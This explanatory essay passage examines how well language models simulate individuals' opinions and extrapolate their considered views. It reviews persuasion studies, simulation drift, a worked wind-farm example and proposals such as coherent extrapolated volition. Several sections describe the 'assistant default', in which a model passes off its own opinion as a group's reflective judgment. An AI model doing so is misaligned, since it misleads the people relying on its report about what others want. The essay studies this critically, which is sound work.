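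The models also failed to identify which comments people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the model's using Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three comments make three pairs. If a person ranks them A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Each model's average τ was between −0.04 and 0.02, about what random rankings would produce.

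Real participants disagreed with one another about the comments, while each model tended to favour the same ones whichever person it was simulating. This is the same flattening, but of people's reasons instead of their opinions. It also means the task may have been nearly impossible for a model given only a short profile.

### Personas added little

Pohl and colleagues also removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts given to three models. This made the results slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others, with no consistent pattern. For GPT-5-Mini, the average difference from people's ratings was 0.011 with the full persona and −0.005 with both demographics and personality scores removed.

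One likely reason is that these traits hardly predicted how real participants changed their minds. Their first rating, the topic and their familiarity with it mattered, but the only demographic trait that made a clear difference was working part-time instead of full-time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B relied on agreeableness, and GPT-5.2 relied on ethnicity and education, though none of these made a clear difference among people.

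The choice of topics may have contributed to this result. Pohl and colleagues avoided subjects so closely tied to identity that people would refuse to change their minds, and a person's background may matter more for opinions on abortion than for opinions on penalty shootouts.

### Without the real starting point

In another experiment, the models had to guess each person's first rating from the persona and familiarity score, then update that guess after reading the comments. All six predicted too few strong opinions at the start, and their second ratings differed reliably from people's, even for the five models that had shown no bias before.

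Much of the models' earlier success therefore came from having the real first rating. Most people's ratings change little after they read three comments, so the first rating is already a good guide to the second.

Proma and colleagues had the same difficulty with starting opinions. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and those of the individuals it simulated was 0.31. On a scale from 0 to 4, models that reason before answering gave the statements an average rating of 1.45, while people gave them 2.25. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have been better at spotting errors than the people they were simulating. A simulated person who starts out better informed can't show how the real person would respond to the correction.

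### Simulation drift

Many simulations of social media run for several rounds. In each round, every simulated person reads the others' posts and updates their opinion. Only the first round can start from real opinions, and many designers assign random ones instead. Every later round starts from the previous round's output, including its errors. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting build-up of error *simulation drift*.

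Suppose that 40% of a group hold strong opinions, and that one in ten of those people softens in each round of discussion. A model that favours neutral positions simulates three in ten of them softening. The table compares a simulation that continues from its own results with one that receives the real opinions before every round.

| Share with strong opinions | Real people | Continuing from its own results | Given real opinions each round |
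|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After round 1 | 36% | 28% | 28% |
| After round 2 | 32.4% | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| After round 3 | 29.2% | 13.7% | 22.7% |

The model pulls opinions towards neutrality in every round of both simulations. In the one that continues from its own results, the gap grows from 8 percentage points to about 15, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out over several rounds, as random errors partly would. In the other, the gap shrinks slightly to 6.5, because fewer strong opinions are left to soften.

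Pohl and colleagues simulated only one round, so they inferred drift from the failure with guessed starting points. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *DEBATE*. They put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each participant privately rated their opinion before and after writing short posts and chatting for four minutes with each of the other three in turn.

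The researchers then simulated the participants in two ways. In one, the model always continued from what the real people had written. In the other, it continued from its own earlier messages, as it would in an ordinary simulation. Errors were consistently larger in the second case, even after the researchers trained a model on human conversations.

The simulated groups also agreed too quickly. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among real people and by 0.34 among people simulated by Llama 3.1 8B. One man began by firmly rejecting the idea that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and he still rejected it at the end. His simulated counterpart said he had changed his mind and finished in full agreement.

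Including a person's initial opinion and first post in the prompt seems to limit how much simulated groups converge. When Chuang and colleagues removed both from GPT-4o mini's prompt, its groups converged about twice as much. Training Llama on human conversations brought its convergence much closer to people's, but it still made errors in individual opinions. These discussions lasted under half an hour, so they can't show how far a simulation would drift over weeks.

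### Would this reply change the author's mind?

On the forum that supplied Pohl's comments, people who post can mark a reply with a delta if it changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 replies that had earned a delta directly, and paired each with a reply to the same post that had not. They gave eight models one reply at a time and asked each model to answer, in the role of the person who wrote the post, whether the reply had changed their view.

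The models agreed only slightly with the real authors. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong about 41% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 46%. The models agreed with one another more than with the authors.

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had similar error rates but made opposite mistakes. When GLM was wrong, it had usually rejected a reply that had worked, while Gemini had usually accepted one that had failed. The researchers then asked the models to predict the author's reaction as outside observers, and all eight predicted persuasion less often. When Gemini answered as the author, it wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of all judgments and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. When it answered as an observer, those figures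 were 8.6% and 38.2%. Someone using Gemini to find out whether an author was open-minded would have got opposite answers from the two prompts.

People and models also responded to different arguments. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both, but people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of people and 24% of their simulated counterparts. That comparison rests on about 60 replies, because few people on the forum rely on emotion alone.

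This was a harder test than Pohl's in one respect, because the models had no information about the author except the post. The study also didn't test human readers on the same predictions, and they might have done little better. The labels are imperfect too, since an author may be persuaded later in the conversation, or without admitting it.

### How close this comes to reflection

Reading three comments by strangers takes a few minutes. These experiments didn't try to reproduce what happens when someone rethinks basic income after losing a job, or weight-loss drugs after months of talking with a sister who takes one. Even a perfect prediction of the second rating would mainly show how a person reacts to brief persuasion.

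A change of rating is also poor evidence of careful thought. Pohl and colleagues told participants afterwards that the comments came from Reddit and might have contained false information. A participant may have moved from 1 to −1 because they believed a false claim, or kept the same rating after weighing all three comments and rejecting them for good reasons.

Failing this test is still a bad sign for extrapolation, which has to start from people's present opinions, but it doesn't prove that reflection is unpredictable. Short-term changes depend partly on mood and chance, while a considered view might be more stable and so easier to predict. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

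In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated citizens using profiles of real respondents to a 2017 poll in South Korea about the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens exchanged arguments and often changed position, but they did not reproduce the real participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed between surveys.

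Simulated opinions can even move in the opposite direction from real ones. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested five leading models by giving balanced information to simulated American partisans. The partisans simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile to the opposing party, whereas real people in deliberative polls became less hostile. Citizens simulated by such models could still help collect arguments for real participants to consider, as *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests.

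## How these distortions affect estimates of what people would endorse on reflection

Researchers can check a simulated deliberative poll because real citizens went through the same discussion. Extrapolation is harder to check, since it aims at the views people would hold after far more information and thought than anyone is likely to give them. A language model will still produce an answer. To do so it has to complete three steps, although a single prompt may run them together:

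1. **Portrayal:** describe what the person or group thinks now.
2. **Reflection:** simulate how those views would change with better information and careful thought.
3. **Reporting:** state the result as the view of that person or group.

Flattening, caricature and excess consistency mostly arise during portrayal. The assistant default and framing leakage can arise at any stage, but they matter most during reflection, when the model has to judge which arguments a thoughtful person would accept. Reporting can flatten the result again, because a summary that begins "On reflection, residents would want" leaves little room to mention residents who would still disagree.

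### A town split 70 to 30

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults is deciding whether to allow a wind farm on the hill above it. The farm would bring in money and spoil the view. Some people on each side have mixed feelings, and a year of learning and arguing would change some of their minds.

| Residents | Number | In favour now | In favour after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporters, who want the money and don't mind the view | 500 | 500 | 500 |
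| Torn supporters, who want the money but love the hill | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Torn opponents, who love the hill but want the money | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| Firm opponents, who love the hill and don't want the money | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 700 | 610 |

The correct estimate is therefore 61% in favour. Each distortion moves the model's estimate away from this figure in a different way, even if the model makes no other mistakes.

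Flattening removes dissenters before reflection begins. In the extreme case, the model gives everyone the town's most common answer and simulates 1,000 supporters. A milder version can happen by accident. If each answer is a single word, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9 and 84% of the simulated town starts in favour. If the same share of each side is torn, and torn people change their minds at the same rates as before, the estimate after reflection is 72%. The real error could be larger, because some torn supporters may change their minds only after talking to an opponent, and the simulated town has about half as many opponents.

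Caricature makes the dispute look deeper than it is. Suppose residents rate how much the hill matters to them from 0 to 10, and supporters average 5 while opponents average 7. A model that doubles this gap but keeps the town's overall average will put them at 4.4 and 8.4. Now someone proposes a smaller farm behind the ridge, which anyone with a rating of 8 or lower will accept. The typical opponent would accept it, but the typical simulated opponent, at 8.4, would refuse. The council might then abandon a compromise that most of the town would have accepted.

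When a model makes people too consistent, it removes the tensions that could lead them to change their minds on reflection. It would simulate the torn supporters as people who never cared much for the hill, and the torn opponents as people with no use for the money. The split would still be 700 to 300, so comparing the simulation with a real vote would reveal no problem. But none of the simulated people would have a reason to reconsider, so the estimate after reflection would still be 70%, and the town would appear to have thought the matter over and kept its first opinion.

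Yudkowsky gives an example of what such a model would miss in one person. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is that he hates Steve, but he also believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. Given time to grow less hateful, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. A simulation that removes the contradiction may portray a man who sincerely thinks Steve is a danger and so has no such mistake to correct on reflection.

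Yudkowsky calls this kind of self-contradiction "muddle", and calls unpredictability in what someone would come to want "spread". If there was too much of either, his proposed AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down safely instead of guessing. A simulation that hides muddle and spread would keep this safeguard from working. It would also give opinions the wrong weight, because in Yudkowsky's scheme a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Turning the 120 torn opponents into firm ones would give them a veto they might not want.

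### How a model's own opinion can look like human agreement

Extrapolation treats agreement as a sign that it is working. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's idea, has the AI act on what most people would predictably want once extrapolated. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, for example, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The assistant default can produce the appearance of agreement because the same model does everybody's thinking. A simple way to describe the effect is:

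estimate = (1 − *w*) × the group's real view on reflection + *w* × the model's own view

Here *w* is how far the model replaces people's reasoning with its own. Suppose that 61% of our town and 20% of a neighbouring town would favour a wind farm on reflection, and that the model is entirely in favour. If *w* is 0.5, the estimates are 80.5% and 60%, so the neighbouring town appears to want the farm when it would reject it. If *w* is 0.9, the estimates are 96% and 92%, and the two towns appear to agree almost completely. The model may well be right about wind farms, but its opinion is not evidence of what either town thinks.

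People who learn the same facts often come closer to agreeing, so a narrowing gap in the model's estimates doesn't by itself show that the model is substituting its own view.

Framing leakage enters because someone has to tell the model what reflection consists of. A council officer might ask what residents would want "once they understood the benefits", and a campaigner what they would want "once they understood what they were losing". Each would probably get back their own view of the town, presented as the residents' considered judgment. Even neutral wording may not prevent this. People in stories who think long and hard often change their minds, so asking for reflection may itself signal that the answer should change.

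### Asking a model to do what someone would have wanted

The most direct way to use a model for extrapolation is to put the whole task in its instructions. Oleg Trott's online essay *Alignment* proposes doing this with a future superintelligent AI built on a very good language model. The AI's goal, written in plain English, would be to do what a chosen person, as they were before the superintelligence existed, would have wanted, "having considered this carefully for a while".

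This approach has some advantages. The AI would gain nothing by manipulating the person now, because only the person's earlier wishes count. It would also have no reward signal to exploit. A more capable model should understand the instruction better, including that the person would not have wanted everyone turned into paperclips.

A commenter on the essay objected that a language model with no post-training produces the text most likely to follow such an instruction, rather than carrying it out. A web page that begins "Notes From a Prompt Factory" continues with fiction about a prompt factory, and a better model will be more certain to write fiction. Similarly, the most likely text after a request for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant is wrong or made up, because nobody has written the real ones.

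Trott replied that one could just as well describe people as clumps of molecules, and that talk of goals is a charitable interpretation in both cases. The commenter answered convincingly that an exact simulation of the molecules in someone picking an apple would show the apple coming off the tree, whereas an exact prediction of the text after that heading would still be fiction. Nobody has written down a person's considered wishes, just as nobody has written down the fusion blueprints.

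The objection is weaker against a model trained to follow instructions, since it would at least try to answer. But that training is also the main source of the assistant default. The wishes a model attributes to the person may therefore be those of the typical author of such text if the model lacks this training, or those of the Assistant character if it has it.

Another commenter separated the problems of choosing the right goal, building a machine that reliably pursues it, and making the machine good at working out what the person would have wanted. Solving the first two would not solve the third, because a machine that reliably pursued someone's considered wishes could still be relying on a caricature of that person.

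### Does a wrong starting point matter?

Reflection is supposed to change people's views, so an error about their present views might not affect an estimate of what they would endorse on reflection. Suppose half the town wrongly believes that the turbines would keep them awake, but the simulation puts the figure at a quarter. Once real and simulated residents learn how loud the turbines are, they believe the same thing, and the error disappears. This argument is correct for mistaken beliefs about facts.

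This argument is much weaker when applied to what people care about, because a resident can't learn from noise measurements how much the hill should matter. It also doesn't help with the assistant default or framing leakage, which distort the reflection itself. If people reached the same conclusion wherever they started, there would be no reason to simulate this town instead of any other.

A different defence is that errors about individuals cancel out across a population. For an average, this is a matter of arithmetic:

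expected squared error = *b*² + *σ*² / *n*

*σ* is the typical size of the random error in the estimate for one person, *n* is the number of people and *b* is any error the estimates all share. If the random error is about 20 points, the average of 1,000 estimates will typically be off by only 0.6 points. If all 1,000 also lean 10 points towards the model's opinion, the average will be about 10 points off, and simulating more people won't fix that.

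Some evidence supports the defence, since most of the models in Pohl and colleagues' study had no reliable bias on average. But an estimate of what the town could agree on also depends on how many people disagree, how strongly they disagree, and how many are torn. Flattening and excess consistency can distort all of these without changing the average.

The most interesting reply is that a simulated answer might be better than a person's own. What someone says on a given day is a mixture of a settled view, a passing mood and the odd slip. Averaging over similar people removes the moods and slips, so an answer close to the conditional mean could be nearer to someone's settled view than the answer they actually gave. A person's answer has three parts:

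answer = conditional mean + lasting personal difference + passing noise

The conditional mean removes the noise in a person's own answer, but it also removes the person's lasting difference from that mean. It is therefore a better estimate of their settled view than their own answer only if lasting differences vary less than noise does.

Figures from two of the earlier studies allow a rough comparison between the conditional mean and the person's own answer. Ahn and colleagues estimate that about 39% of the variation in people's answers is noise, and the facts in Suchecki and Florès's personas explained about 19%. If those facts explain only stable differences, the remaining 42% is stable difference that the profile misses. The squared errors would then be 0.42 for the conditional mean and 0.39 for the person's own answer. A weighted average of the two would have an error of only about 0.20,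 so combining a good forecast with a real answer could be much more accurate than using either alone.

The two figures come from different surveys, so the calculation is only illustrative. The reply partly answers the complaint about excess consistency, since some human inconsistency is noise. It is less helpful when a model is used alone, because the models' answers only partly matched the conditional mean and the combined method requires asking the person. A view can also be stable without being considered, since people keep prejudices for decades.

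### A personal model that asks questions

All three replies accept that the portrayal will be poor. *Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal by the writer Gwern Branwen, aims to improve it by training a model to imitate one user's personality, values and preferences instead of playing a helpful assistant. Developers would start with a model chosen for the variety of its output, train it on everything available about the user, such as emails and chat logs, and continue training as new text arrived.

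The model would also ask the user questions, for example when several trained versions of it disagree. It would learn from each answer, so it should not need to ask again. Branwen expects many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day. He argues that people's differences in personality and values may take only kilobits to describe, in which case a few well-chosen questions could be more useful than millions of words of old messages.

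Training a model on one person addresses the assistant default better than any of the other replies, because it removes the assistant. It should also reduce flattening. Branwen says that GPT-3 seemed to understand him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model had access to millions more words of his writing. That is one person's impression, but it fits what the experiments found about post-training. Branwen speculates that a model with a settled identity would treat a prompt as something to read instead of an order to obey, which might reduce framing leakage too. The digital twins tested so far gained little from extra data, but they could not ask their person about a new subject.

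Branwen has founded a startup to pursue the plan, but it was still untested in the summer of 2026, when he was exploring a first prototype based on his own writing. The plan is also only a limited reply, because he says it does not require solving value extrapolation. The user is supposed to do the reflecting, and the model learns from the result, so the plan can't help a patient in a coma or an author who has died.

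Branwen would judge the model partly by how often its user endorses its output, and he describes the ideal reaction as recognising what one would have said, "but better". But a user may endorse the output because the model persuaded them rather than understood them. The same doubt applies to the Singapore study of treatment choices.

### When there may be no considered view to find

In the town example, 61% is the right answer and the model misses it. Philosophers have long asked whether real people have a right answer of this kind. A person's present wishes can rest on ignorance. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. For this reason, full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she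 knew everything relevant.

The philosopher David Sobel had already argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that a person may be unable to judge some lives without living them, and living one may leave them unable to judge another fairly.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. In the first, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy she lacks to understand how this feels to them. It is then unclear why she should care what that more empathetic self wants, any more than someone who hates chocolate should order a chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who loves it. The second objection is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity would have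 to be so changeable that it had no standpoint from which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything, not to one who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) similarly argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want us to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to us. Yudkowsky advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, although he thinks different precautions apply to an AI.

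These positions all favour short extrapolations. Telling simulated residents how loud the turbines are and how much money they would bring is fairly safe. Simulating the residents after a thousand years of philosophy is much less safe, and would not be safe even if the model represented their current views perfectly.

People might also reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. One comment on Trott's essay collects many objections of this kind, including that someone's mood on hearing an argument can influence whether they come to trust it, and that there is no single correct way to make a person more intelligent. In the town, perhaps 60% of torn supporters would change their minds if they heard first from a shepherd who works on the hill, but only 20% if they heard first from the engineer. The town would then end up 61% in favour if the shepherd spoke first and 69% if the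 engineer did, and the midpoint, 65%, would describe neither outcome.

Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would want. But residents may disagree about how to reflect, just as they disagree about wind farms. Asking what they would decide after more thought can't settle this disagreement, because someone must first choose how they would reflect.

One reasonable reply to this comment is that a moderate amount of extra thought might lead in a fairly consistent direction even if unlimited thought has no single endpoint. Another is that many different futures would be far better than the present, so picking any of them could be a good outcome. This second reply works for things almost everyone wants, such as avoiding extinction, but it is less comforting in a dispute like the wind farm, where each outcome favours different people.

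Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that a single extrapolated will is the right aim. They reject the idea that everyone in a society would, as their better self, endorse the same deep objective, and that people disagree only because of misunderstanding. They think societies contain disagreements that no argument will remove, and hold together because they have ways of resolving conflict. Aiming for one set of values may mean that one group imposes its own on the rest.

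On this view, the town needs a fair vote, compensation for the people nearest the turbines and a right of appeal more than it needs to improve on the 61% estimate. Flattening and the assistant default would be especially harmful because they would make these arrangements look unnecessary. In Yudkowsky's defence, his proposal does not assume that everyone would agree, and it is meant to hold back where wishes conflict. Ways of resolving conflict also depend on people accepting them. Asking whether the losing side would accept a vote after thinking about it still requires extrapolation, though much less of it.

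### Checks a user could run

It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether the model has misrepresented a person or the person has no considered view. More real data about the person should reduce the misrepresentation, but it can't reveal a considered view that the person doesn't have. A model with too little variety may predict the same conclusion every time for someone who could have reached a different one, and an erratic model may predict different conclusions for someone whose view is settled. Comparing several runs can help to distinguish these cases.

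| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the simulated starting views with a real survey, including their spread and the correlations between them | Too little spread, too wide a gap or too few mixed views | Flattening, caricature or excess consistency |
| Repeat the reflection from people's real answers | The endpoint moves a long way | Errors in the portrayal affect the result |
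| Repeat it with no persona, then with a very different one | The endpoint hardly moves | The assistant default |
| Reverse the wording of the question and of the instruction to reflect | The endpoint follows the wording | Framing leakage |
| Replace the arguments with irrelevant reading, such as an article about tides | People change their minds anyway | The model changes views because the prompt mentions reflection |
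| Change the order of the arguments | The endpoint changes | An unstable model, or no single considered view |

Comparing the endpoint with one reached without a persona takes the least work of these checks, but it is the easiest to misread. If the endpoint stays the same, the model may be giving its own opinion, or the facts may lead anyone to the same answer. Trying a model from another developer helps only a little, because models learn from much of the same text. It is better to take a few real people with different backgrounds through a short version of the reflection and see whether they converge too. If the endpoint changes, the persona has had an effect, but a caricature would also change it.

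The check on order also needs real people. Half of a small group could hear from the shepherd first, and the other half from the engineer first. If their conclusions differ about as much as the simulated ones do, the town may have no single considered view, and the user should report a range. If order changes only the simulated residents' conclusions, the model is causing the difference.

Finally, a user can show people the estimate, with the reasons for it, and ask whether they agree. To find out how much of their agreement comes from persuasion, the user could instead show half of them the opposite conclusion, argued equally well. If most people in both halves say they would have reached the conclusion they were shown, their agreement is very little evidence for either one.
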